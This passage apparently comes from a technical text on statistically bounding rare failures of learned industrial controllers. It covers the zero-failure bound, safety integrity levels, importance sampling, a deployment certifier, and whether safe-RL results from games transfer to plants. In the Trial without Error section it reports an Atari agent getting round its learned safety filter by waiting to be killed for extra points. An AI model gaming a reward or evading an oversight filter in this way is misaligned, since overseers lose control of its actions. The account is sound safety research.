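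## Estimating rare failures and deciding whether to deploy

Brandner and Lucia's learned recipe completed 50 batches without a violation. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a failure probability 50 clean batches can support.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fixed policy fails in each episode with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that it completes n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean episodes, the evaluator wants the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result. At 95% confidence, that is the value at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

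(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up from 2.996. For 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
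|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The 50 clean batches are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails in one batch in 17. The warehouse manager who accepts one collision in 7.5 million trips would need 22.5 million clean trips, which would take the fleet of 50 taxis three years.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator needs 58% more episodes to support the same claim. Discarding the failure and restarting the count invalidates the test, because a policy whose failure probability is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14. Testing 14 such policies and installing one that had no failures has the same flaw. If the evaluator retrains the policy after a failure, the earlier clean episodes no longer count because they came from a different policy.

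### From episodes to operating hours

Safety engineers usually work in failures per hour. The main international standard, IEC 61508, covers safety functions that electrical and programmable equipment performs, such as closing a feed valve when the pressure gets too high. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists a range of hourly failure rates for functions that act continuously or at least once a year, and a range of failure probabilities per demand for those that act less often. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies the zero-failure bound to the upper end of each range.

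| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand | Clean hours needed (95%) | The same in years | The same in 48-hour episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300,000 | 34 | 6,250 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3 million | 342 | 62,500 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30 million | 3,425 | 625,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300 million | 34,247 | 6.25 million |

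Since episodes differ in length, the same number of clean episodes supports very different hourly rates. These are the upper limits for three simulators:

| Clean episodes | PC-Gym reactor (25 minutes) | Papermaking (8 hours) | Tennessee Eastman (48 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2 × 10⁻² | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

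A million failure-free episodes are enough to reach the numerical range of SIL 1 in the first simulator, SIL 2 in the second and SIL 3 in the third, but a thousand are not enough to reach SIL 1 in any of them.

Dividing by the length of an episode treats every hour as equally dangerous, which can overestimate the failure rate because a test episode often contains a disturbance that the plant meets only occasionally. Suppose each Tennessee Eastman episode contains one disturbance and the real plant has one a month. A thousand episodes without a failure then give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure probability per disturbance. This is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of operation, 15 times lower than the figure in the table. To justify the lower figure, the evaluator has to show that the controller does not fail between disturbances and that the once-a-month rate comes from plant records.

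Converting episodes to hours can also overstate the evidence for safety. A million 48-hour episodes add up to 48 million hours, but none is long enough to show wear that builds up over weeks.

### Where a learned controller fits in the standard

The levels apply to safety functions, not to ordinary process controllers. In a process plant, a separate protection system acts when the controller has lost control. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not let an operator claim a failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that is not safety-related. An operator who needs to claim a lower rate must build the controller as a safety system.

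According to Lundteigen, the current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions, so that route is not available to a neural network. A trained network's specification is only implicit in its training data, and engineers cannot review it line by line. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third edition, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists a clarification about artificial intelligence among the draft's changes.

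For now, then, a learned policy belongs in the ordinary control role with independent protection behind it. Each time the policy loses control, it places a demand on the protection system, and an accident requires both to fail:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the protection fails on demand

In Lundteigen's example, one demand a year and a failure probability of 0.005 give one hazardous event in 200 years.

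Showing with 95% confidence that a policy causes less than one demand a year on the protection system takes three simulated years without a demand. That is 548 Tennessee Eastman episodes, which require a modest amount of computing. A hundred episodes without a demand are too few, because at the same confidence level they can't rule out rates of up to 5.5 demands a year. At that rate, the protection system would no longer be in the low-demand mode for which engineers calculate a failure probability per demand.

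The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If the policy and the protection system read the same temperature sensor, one stuck reading can make the policy overheat the reactor and prevent the protection system from detecting the overheating.

### Conditions that the bound requires

The formula for deriving a safety integrity level (SIL) from failure-free operating hours requires future inputs to have the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that many developers want to get a SIL by putting their operating hours into this formula. In a typical case, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and needs 30 million for SIL 3. The logs do not establish SIL 3, because the exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown almost never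 repeats, so nobody can show that the distribution will stay the same.

They mean "the same" literally. A particular combination of inputs can switch some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it does not perform its normal function. A new user whose inputs match the historical record except for that one combination will see failures that never appeared in the record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

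The formula also requires the evaluator to detect every failure. If the log misses what happens between control steps, a failing policy can appear to have no failures. Finally, the episodes have to be independent. In SafeOR-Gym's deterministic environments, a fixed policy produces ten nearly identical episodes, so the ten count as one episode in the formula.

Some of this is easier in a simulator than in an operating plant. The evaluator can specify a distribution of starting states and disturbances, draw fresh values for every episode and reset everything in between. The bound is then valid for the simulator under that distribution, but running more episodes cannot show whether the plant follows the same distribution. IEC (2000) warns in its guide to testing techniques that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, even with good data.

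### Importance sampling

Random testing is slow because most episodes end without a failure. Estimating the per-episode failure probability p to within about 10%, rather than just bounding it, requires roughly 100 failures and therefore about 100/p episodes.

Suppose the temperature of a reactor's feed jumps once per episode. The size of the jump follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 K, and the controller fails whenever the jump exceeds 20 K. It fails in about one episode in 31,600, so random testing would take around 3.2 million episodes to produce about 100 failures.

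With importance sampling, the evaluator draws the jumps from another distribution g, in which large jumps are common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely that jump is in the plant, compared with how likely it was in the test:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[episode i fails] · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here f is the plant's distribution and xᵢ is the jump in episode i. If g is the same bell curve moved to a mean of 20 K, half of the episodes fail, so the unweighted estimate of the failure probability would be 50%. A failure at 20 K has a weight of 0.00034, and one at 25 K has a weight of 0.000006. On average the weighted sum gives the correct probability, 0.003%, and about 450 episodes are enough for 10% precision.

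The method can also be badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the controller has a second weakness and fails whenever the feed temperature drops by more than 17.5 K. Its true failure probability is then 0.026%, about eight times higher. The 450 episodes would still give an estimate of 0.003% with a narrow margin of error, because a bell curve centred on 20 K almost never produces such a drop. Drawing some of the jumps from a curve centred on −20 K would fix this, but only an evaluator who suspected the second weakness would think to do it.

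Importance sampling also works poorly when there are many random inputs, because each episode's weight is a product of one factor per input. If the evaluator shifts an independent disturbance by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 960 steps, the weights vary so much that a million episodes estimate an ordinary average about as precisely as 70 unweighted ones. Shifting a few important quantities, such as the size and timing of one fault, therefore works better.

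### Searching for failures

A search algorithm looks for weaknesses that nobody suspected. It uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario, moving towards conditions in which the controller does worse. If a failure exists, the search usually finds it much sooner than random testing and gives the engineer an example to study.

If a search produces 80 failures in 200 runs, the 40% measures how well the search worked, not the failure rate. The runs are not random draws from plant conditions, and because each run depends on those before it, there is usually no simple g for reweighting them. For the same reason, an evaluator whose search finds no failures in 1,000 runs can't apply the 3/n rule.

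An evaluator can still use the search to plan a random test. Suppose every failure it found involved a sensor delay of more than four steps, and plant records show such delays in 0.1% of episodes. The evaluator then draws 1,000 new random episodes with these long delays, of which 300 fail, and 1,000 without them, of which none fail.

| Conditions | Share of plant episodes | Failure probability | Contribution to the total |
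|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay | 0.1% | about 30% | about 0.03% |
| Everything else | 99.9% | at most 0.3% | at most 0.3% |

Most of the uncertainty now comes from the conditions in which the search found no failures. The next runs should test those conditions, even though the controller performs visibly badly under long delays.

### How a certifier scores a policy

*DEPLOY-RL* combines a search with a statistical test to decide whether an operator should install a policy. It tests each policy under the stress settings described earlier. In papermaking, these range from 0 to 0.15 for sensor noise, 0 to 5 for delay and 0 to 0.2 for drift. The operator writes a "deployment contract" that gives the probability of each condition once the policy is deployed. In the experiments, the contract is 70% normal and 30% stressed conditions.

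In each condition x, the policy gets a deployability score:

f(x) = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3·CVaR + 0.2·t/H)

where v is the violation rate, CVaR is the conditional value at risk for the worst 5%, t is the recovery time and H is the length of the episode. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

This is a lenient definition. A controller with a violation rate of 10%, a tail risk of 0.2 and a recovery time of 0.4 of the episode scores

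1 − (0.05 + 0.06 + 0.08) = 0.81

and passes. On Tennessee Eastman, 10% of an episode is nearly five hours. In papermaking, a violation means that the paper's weight is more than 2% from its target or its moisture more than 1.5%, so the result is bad paper, and trading it against recovery time is reasonable. The same trade makes no sense for a runaway reaction. The score has no separate term for a catastrophic state, so an evaluator who needs one would have to set the score to zero whenever it occurs.

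The weights come from the researchers' judgement. Changing them by 20% moved the main result by about 1.2 percentage points.

A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of conditions drawn from the contract. If all its failures happen under stress, it can fail in one of every six stressed episodes and still count as safe. On Tennessee Eastman, a policy at the 5% limit would fail in about nine 48-hour episodes a year.

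### How the certifier reaches a decision

The process has three stages:

1. A search looks for the boundary between passing and failing conditions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score in untested conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. The next run goes to the condition with the highest value of −|μ − h| + βσ + γw, where μ is the predicted score, h is 0.8, σ is the uncertainty and w is higher for conditions that are likely under the contract. The search therefore favours borderline, uncertain and likely conditions.
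2. A small neural network, the certifier, reads a summary of the search and predicts the policy's risk, p̂, between 0 and 1. It learned to do this from 200 other policies.
3. A further 500 policies show how far the certifier tends to underestimate risk. This gives a safety margin q, which is added to p̂.

The decision follows from p̂ and q:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | p̂ + q ≤ 0.05 |
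| Reject | p̂ > 0.05 |
| Abstain and use the fallback controller | Anything else |

*DEPLOY-RL* uses the search results only as input to the certifier's prediction, which avoids the mistake of averaging failures found by search. The evaluator labels each of the 500 calibration policies as safe or unsafe by running it in fresh conditions drawn at random from the contract.

### How small the safety margin must be

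The margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. Each calibration policy gets an error score

s = max(0, y − p̂)

where y is 1 if the policy is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A safe policy always scores 0. An unsafe policy scores 1 − p̂, so the score is high when the certifier thought it was safe. With 500 policies and an allowed error of 10%, q is the 451st smallest score.

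A policy can be deployed only if q is at most 0.05, because p̂ is never negative. This requires at least 451 of the 500 scores to be 0.05 or lower. An unsafe policy scores that low only if its predicted risk is at least 0.95. If the certifier predicts a lower risk for 50 or more unsafe policies, the rule will never deploy any policy, however good it is.

Suppose 150 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe. The certifier then has to give at least 101 of them a predicted risk of 0.95 or more. It would fail to do this if it accurately predicted the share of conditions in which each policy fails, because a policy that fails in 20% of conditions would get a prediction of 0.20 and an error score of 0.80. The certifier therefore has to predict the probability that a policy is unsafe. The rule then compares that probability with 0.05, which the contract defines as the largest acceptable share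 of failing conditions. Both quantities happen to use the same threshold, and an operator who changed it for one would need to consider the other separately.

At the other extreme, if at most 49 of the calibration policies are unsafe, q is zero, so the calibration adds no margin and the rule never abstains. The guarantee still holds, but trivially, because deploying every policy in the pool would also produce fewer than 10% unsafe deployments.

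### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem in *DEPLOY-RL* states that

P[policy is deployed and unsafe] ≤ 10%

The experiments report a different quantity, the false-go rate, which is the share of deployed policies that are unsafe:

false-go rate = P[deployed and unsafe] / P[deployed]

If a certifier examines 100 policies and deploys 20, of which eight are unsafe, the unsafe deployments are 8% of all policies examined, which is within the theorem's 10% limit. But the false-go rate is the unsafe share of deployed policies, which is 40%. Dividing the 10% limit by the share of policies deployed cannot lower it, so the theorem can never guarantee a false-go rate below 10%. The reported 4.4% is an experimental result, which the theorem does not guarantee.

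The theorem also describes an average over policies from the same source as the calibration set. The 500 calibration policies came from 18 configurations of the learning algorithm, each with about 28 seeds. An operator would more likely train many policies and submit the best one, and the paper lists this kind of selection as something that invalidates the theorem.

A much simpler test works for a 5% limit. If a policy completes 59 random conditions from the contract without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of them. *DEPLOY-RL* uses an average of 152 runs per policy. With that many random runs, the evaluator could allow up to three failures, and an unsafe policy would have only about a 5% chance of passing. A policy that fails in 1% of conditions would pass 93% of the time. This test needs no certifier and no calibration policies, which would take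 250,000 runs to label at 500 runs each. Its result also applies to the particular policy tested, provided the evaluator chose that policy before the test.

None of the paper's 14 baselines is a test of this kind. The closest is a grid of conditions with a pass rule. A search like this one would be more useful at much stricter limits, such as 0.01%, where the random test needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. But the calibration labels would then also need at least 30,000 runs per policy, or at least 15 million in total.

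### Results on papermaking and Tennessee Eastman

The papermaking simulator is a digital twin with 18 sensors and three actuators. The researchers checked it against production records that they had not used to build it, comparing the spread of each variable, its variation over time and its response to a sudden change. The twin is proprietary, so other researchers can repeat only the Tennessee Eastman half of the study. Averaged over both processes, these were the results for selected methods:

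| Method | False-go rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *DEPLOY-RL* | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Deep ensemble (several networks whose disagreement signals doubt) | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| AST, a search for failures | 9.2% | 81.4% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| CPO | 12.8% | 89.4% |
| PID | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 97.2% |

The false-go rate is about half that of the deep ensemble, the best baseline in this comparison. The gap is smaller, 4.8% against 7.2%, in a second comparison that adjusts every method to 85% coverage and includes a standard boundary search called straddle. Straddle needed only 185 runs per policy, so the claimed doubling of efficiency holds only against the other baselines, which needed 280 to 320.

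The paper presents its method as the only one with a false-go rate below 5% and coverage above 85%, which is true on average. The false-go rate was 3.7% for papermaking but slightly exceeded the target, at 5.1%, for Tennessee Eastman, the harder and more hazardous process.

Coverage is the share of policies that receive a definite decision, including rejection. A certifier that rejected every policy would therefore have 100% coverage and no unsafe deployments. The share of policies that the method deployed would be more informative for an operator, but the paper does not report it.

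The researchers removed three components in turn, and removing abstention raised the false-go rate the most, to 16.4%. The rate was 12.0% without the active search and 8.2% without the contract weighting. If removing abstention meant deploying the doubtful policies, and the full method deployed at least a third of all policies, then more than half of the doubtful ones were unsafe. Yet the certifier had predicted a risk of 5% or less for each of them. Its predictions are evidently useful for ranking policies, but an operator should not read them as probabilities.

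Abstaining is also only as safe as the fallback, which here is a robust MPC with constraints tightened by 15%. There is no separate result for this tightened version, but the baseline robust MPC had a false-go rate of 11.2%, more than twice that of the certified policies. An operator should put the fallback through the same test before relying on it.

### When the plant does not match the contract

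All of these results assume that the plant's conditions follow the contract. When the researchers changed the conditions without updating the certifier, the false-go rate rose quickly:

| Conditions | False-go rate |
|---|---|
| As in the contract | 4.4% |
| 10% mismatch | 7.2% |
| 30% mismatch | 19.4% |
| 30% mismatch, with rolling recalibration | 9.2% |

At a 30% mismatch, nearly one deployed policy in five was unsafe. The paper does not explain how it measures the mismatch percentage, so an operator cannot tell which row applies to a particular plant. Applying a certifier from one process to the other gave a false-go rate of 12% to 15%.

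*DEPLOY-RL* presents these figures as a reason to recalibrate whenever conditions drift from the contract. It describes the method as one gate in a longer process that also includes checks on the digital twin and shadow running, in which the policy receives live plant data but controls nothing.

Recalibration roughly halved the false-go rate at a 30% mismatch, but left it at more than twice the original level. The calibration labels come from running hundreds of policies under the new conditions, and because many of those policies are unsafe, this is possible only in the simulator. The operator therefore has to detect the drift in the plant, reproduce it in the digital twin and recalibrate there while the fallback controller runs the plant.

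## Arguing from game results to industrial control

In *DEPLOY-RL*, applying a certifier from one industrial process to another raised the unsafe share of deployed policies from 4.4% to 12–15%. Much of the research on avoiding catastrophic states uses video games, even though they differ from a chemical plant far more than papermaking does. In a 2022 dissertation aimed partly at what the University of Agder calls "mission-critical systems", Andersen argues that results from strategy games are relevant to industry.

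### The case for strategy games

The argument has three steps:

1. Strategy games and industrial systems share features that make control difficult. Many actions happen at the same time, the controller sees only part of the situation, and chance affects the outcome.
2. Games are cheap to run and easy to reproduce, and failures in them do no damage.
3. A method that fails less often in these games is therefore promising for industry.

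Andersen worked with two such games. In Deep RTS, a player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains units and fights an opponent. In Deep Line Wars, two players build defences and send units across the map to attack each other. Both games run in real time, so an agent that acts too slowly falls behind.

Industrial systems share three features with the games: many agents act at once (twenty taxis move across a warehouse grid), some information is missing (the Tennessee Eastman plant does not measure every flow), and conditions vary unpredictably (as feed temperatures do). A football match also has all three. These features make a system hard to control, but they do not determine how it fails, and neither of the two games contains anything like the feedback that makes a reactor run away.

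A game can also be a harder test than an industrial simulator without being more relevant to industrial control. DVAE's prediction error after 100 steps was about six times larger in two-player Deep RTS than on the largest warehouse grid.

### What might carry over

Whether a game result is promising depends on what is supposed to carry over to the plant.

| What carries over | The claim | Evidence needed |
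|---|---|---|
| The trained policy | The network that learned in one environment is safe in the other | Tests of that same network in the new environment |
| The algorithm | Training with this method also reduces failures in the plant | Runs with and without the method's safety mechanism in both places |
| The ranking | The safest method in the game is the safest in the plant | The same methods, equally well tuned, in many games and plant simulators |
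| The risk estimate | A failure rate or risk score from the game predicts the plant's | Predicted and observed failures in the plant |
| The measure | The same way of counting failures makes sense in both | A reason to think that each counted event corresponds to real harm |

A trained policy can transfer only between versions of the same task. A network that plays Deep RTS outputs commands such as constructing a building, which have no equivalent in reactor control.

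Research on robust transfer deals with the narrower problem of keeping a policy safe when it moves to an environment with somewhat different dynamics. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) study this problem in *Robust transfer of safety-constrained reinforcement learning agents*. *SPiDR* (2025) and *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) address the move from a simulator to a real machine. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) concerns policies that receive no further training after the move, in systems where one part drives the next.

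A common way to state the goal is to require that the cost limit hold for every set of dynamics P in a range U:

C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U

Suppose a taxi travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second each second, depending on its load. A policy that is safe across this range must start braking 2.5 metres before a rack. If worn brakes slow the taxi by only 0.6, the same policy hits the rack at 1 metre per second. Such a guarantee holds only when the real dynamics fall within the assumed range. No sensible range around a reactor's dynamics includes those of the game Deep RTS, so a guarantee of this kind can't extend from the game to the reactor.

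The evidence that algorithms carry over from games to industrial tasks is better. Jansen and colleagues' shield reduced failures in both Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse. DVAE had fewer failures than DQN and PPO in most of its test environments, which included games and warehouse grids. In both studies, however, the researchers adapted their own method to each environment, and the warehouses were simplified.

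Failure rates do not carry over even between versions of the same game. With the shield on, the ghosts still caught Pac-Man far more often in the largest maze than in the smallest.

### Intrinsic fear

Two studies from 2016 and 2017 tried to prevent catastrophes in games directly. The earlier one, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016), examined why a deep Q-network keeps repeating fatal mistakes. The network learns mostly from recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the training data, so the network forgets that the state is bad and enters it again.

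In a small game called Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by about 0.01 at each step. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher up earns more, but the player dies on going past either end. A simple policy solves the game by moving left above some threshold and right below it. An ordinary DQN learned a good policy quickly, then drifted into always moving right and fell off.

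Lipton and colleagues define an avoidable catastrophe as a state that an optimal policy should rarely or never visit, according to prior knowledge. A danger state is one from which the agent could reach a catastrophe within a few steps. They train a second network, the fear model, to predict the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within k steps, and subtract a penalty from the reward:

r_fear = r − λ·F(s′)

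where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fear model has separate memories for dangerous and safe states and draws half of its training examples from each. It never discards the dangerous ones, so it does not forget them.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The Atari results, which counted each lost life as a catastrophe, were less consistent. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear reduced the catastrophe rate and raised the score. In Seaquest, the score rose but the catastrophe rate was similar to that of an ordinary DQN. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, so the comparison is evidence of faster learning more than of greater safety. Intrinsic fear therefore looks promising in Asteroids but not in Seaquest by the dissertation's criterion of failing less often.

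The theory behind the method also assumes that the optimal policy is rarely in a danger state, which suits games better than process plants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, then learning with a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. But a plant is often most profitable when it runs very close to a limit, such as a maximum temperature. If the optimal policy spends all its time within a few steps of that limit, ε is 1 and the bound permits a loss of half the maximum reward. The bound also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes, because it covers only reward.

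The number of steps k needs to suit the system as well. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some agents crashed many times because the fear model detected danger only five moves ahead, too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues increased k to 20 for that task and used 5 for the Atari games. In the Industrial Benchmark, an action's effect on operating cost takes at least five steps to appear in the readings, so a warning five steps ahead could arrive before the readings show any evidence of the problem, or not at all. An engineer would have to choose k again based on the plant's delays.

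### A human overseer in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, set a stricter goal, which was to train an agent without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophic action as one that a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Since nothing in an Atari game meets that description, they chose an event in each of three games and declared it catastrophic:

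- Pong: the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen.
- Space Invaders: the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- Road Runner: the agent loses a life on the first level.

A person watched the agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person. The Blocker is a safety filter that learns from human judgement instead of from a model of the system.

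Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight eliminated catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, where the agents still played well, and reduced the death rate in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At those rates, an industrial controller that acts once a second would fail about every three minutes without oversight and about every three hours with it.

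An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed in a way that a shorter test would have missed. Dying at the right moment lets the agent replay part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not classify this as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

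They also compared blocking with a large penalty alone. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best possible return by 46 points, so a catastrophe could never pay off. The agent still caused catastrophes at a low but steady rate. To find out why, they measured how often the blocked agent attempted one under four conditions:

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
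| At random, using the policy's probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

The agent attempted catastrophic actions less often only when learning stopped, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. If an operator lets a policy keep learning after it passes a safety test, the policy in use is therefore no longer the one that was tested.

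The amount of human work is a serious obstacle. It equals the time per decision, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, that was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations because it was new to the game. If it had already learned to be careful, it would have attempted one about every 100,000 observations, and the same Blocker would have needed 110 days of human attention. Competent industrial controllers also rarely approach a catastrophe, so a Blocker for them would also need a lot of human attention.

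Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course at the last moment. For example, a paddle near the bottom of the screen can move up. Some industrial accidents can also be avoided at the last moment, such as a slow taxi touching a rack. But in a runaway reaction, even full cooling may not be enough beyond a certain temperature, and the critical mistake may have come much earlier.

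### A first-person shooter with cost limits

Both studies treated a failure as a single event, such as a lost life. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) combined games with the cost limits used in modern constrained methods. It has six tasks built in the engine of the shooter Doom, each with three difficulty levels. The agent sees only a first-person image. In one task it collects weapons without exceeding its carrying capacity, and in another it descends a cave without long falls.

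HASARD supports the claim that training in games is fast. A training run of 500 million steps took about two hours. In a speed comparison on the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium ran at 180 frames per second, and at that rate 500 million frames would take 32 days. CRAX later made training on simulated robots much faster too, so this advantage is not specific to games.

The benchmark offers two kinds of constraint. Under a soft constraint, the agent may incur costs up to a limit. Under a hard constraint, a violation ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. These are the rewards for PPO-Lag at the easiest level:

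| Task | What adds to the cost | Reward, soft | Reward, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much | 7.51 | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture | Standing on lava | 42.40 | 1.15 |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up harmful items | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage | Harming neutral units | 29.09 | 0.15 |
| Precipice Plunge | Falling too far | 147.24 | 194.4 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Harming neutral units or itself | 21.49 | 0.03 |

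The agent almost stopped doing five of the six tasks, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the heavy penalty for exploring. CPO behaved similarly in the robot tasks of Wagner and colleagues, where a cost limit of zero led to few violations and negative returns. The same pattern in a shooter game and a robot simulator suggests that the methods cause it, so an engineer should expect it in a plant too.

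Precipice Plunge was the exception. According to the text, PPO-Lag learned to reach the bottom of the cave without a single fall, but its average cost was 0.65. Ordinary PPO, which fell and ended its episode early, had an average cost of 10. If each failed episode has a cost of 10, an average of 0.65 means that PPO-Lag still failed in about 6.5% of episodes.

Tomilin and colleagues also recorded a human player for ten episodes per task. At the hardest level, the person earned more than PPO-PID, their best method, in all six tasks, and about three times as much in Armament Burden. Much of the difference came from preparation. The person threw away heavy weapons that would have been a burden to carry, looked for night vision goggles before the lights went out and pushed explosive barrels away from bystanders before shooting them. None of the learning methods reliably did these things, which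 bring no immediate reward. Many industrial safety procedures require similar preparation, such as purging a vessel before restarting it, so this weakness is worth testing in a plant simulator.

### What games leave out

In a game experiment, the researcher defines what counts as dangerous. This makes failures easy to count, but it skips the work of finding out what can go wrong in a plant and how bad it would be. In Pong, for example, a researcher might forbid the paddle from approaching the bottom of the screen, although doing so is harmless in the ordinary game. If a method keeps the paddle away, it has followed the rule, but the result does not show whether an engineer could write an adequate rule for a reactor.

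Games are also easy to reset. An Atari agent that dies starts again within moments in an undamaged world, so it can learn from thousands of deaths. Intrinsic fear depends only on recognizing a catastrophe after it happens, which is a modest requirement in a game. Its agents needed 14 runs in Adventure Seeker, which in a plant could mean more than a dozen accidents.

Finally, the rules of a game usually stay the same, while equipment in a plant wears out, pipes become dirty and suppliers change. HASARD is a partial exception, because the platforms above the lava move during an episode at the higher levels of Volcanic Venture. But the agent is briefly invulnerable whenever the layout changes, so that it can always avoid the safety cost. A plant controller has no such protection while it adapts. The changes in the game also follow the same pattern in training and testing, so an agent can learn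 to expect them, which makes them easier to handle than gradual wear that never occurred in training.

Every cost in HASARD is avoidable by design. In a plant, a failed pump or a sudden change in feed can leave the controller with no safe action. A method might therefore have a perfect record in HASARD without being tested in that situation.

### An aerial work platform

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of a Driveable Vertical Mast Lift*, Brescia, Maci and colleagues (2023) argue that simple benchmarks can widen the gap between research and industry. Their vehicle weighs several hundred kilograms and lifts a worker in a basket. It must reach a target without entering hazard zones or shaking the basket. They modelled it in the MuJoCo physics engine, matched its weight distribution to a real lift's and placed it in Safety Gym.

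Eight algorithms were trained with three obstacles and tested in a hallway with 20. Each violated the constraints at least once. CPO did best, with few violations, mostly at low speed. PPO and TRPO with Lagrange multipliers reached the target often enough but entered many hazard zones, sometimes at high speed. CVPO, which learns from examples of safe trajectories, had hundreds of violations at about 3 metres per second.

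A binary cost would not have recorded these speeds, though with such a heavy vehicle they could decide whether someone dies.

The study is weaker evidence about the gap between benchmarks and industry. Brescia and colleagues refer to a real industrial use case, but the lift was simulated. They did not run the eight algorithms on a standard benchmark under the same conditions, so they could not measure how much worse the methods did on the lift. Constrained methods often exceed their limits on ordinary benchmarks too. CVPO and the Lagrangian version of DDPG trained for only 333,000 steps, compared with 10 million for the others. Brescia and colleagues explain that each implementation did worse with other numbers of steps, but the difference still makes it hard to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its training.

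The printed reward is also flawed, because it penalises a robot inside a hazard zone by its distance from the centre of the zone. In a zone with a radius of half a metre, the penalty is 0.5 just inside the edge and zero at the centre, so a robot that has already entered can reduce its penalty by driving further in. The code may differ from the formula, but if it doesn't, some of the violations may be due to the reward and not the algorithms.

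To test whether CPO would work on a different machine, Brescia and colleagues raised the basket by 3 metres and added 100 kilograms. The vibrations remained small, which is encouraging for transfer between two versions of one vehicle. However, the reported comparison covers vibrations but not hazard violations, and an operator would want results for both before putting a person in the basket.

### Testing mechanisms instead of certifying controllers

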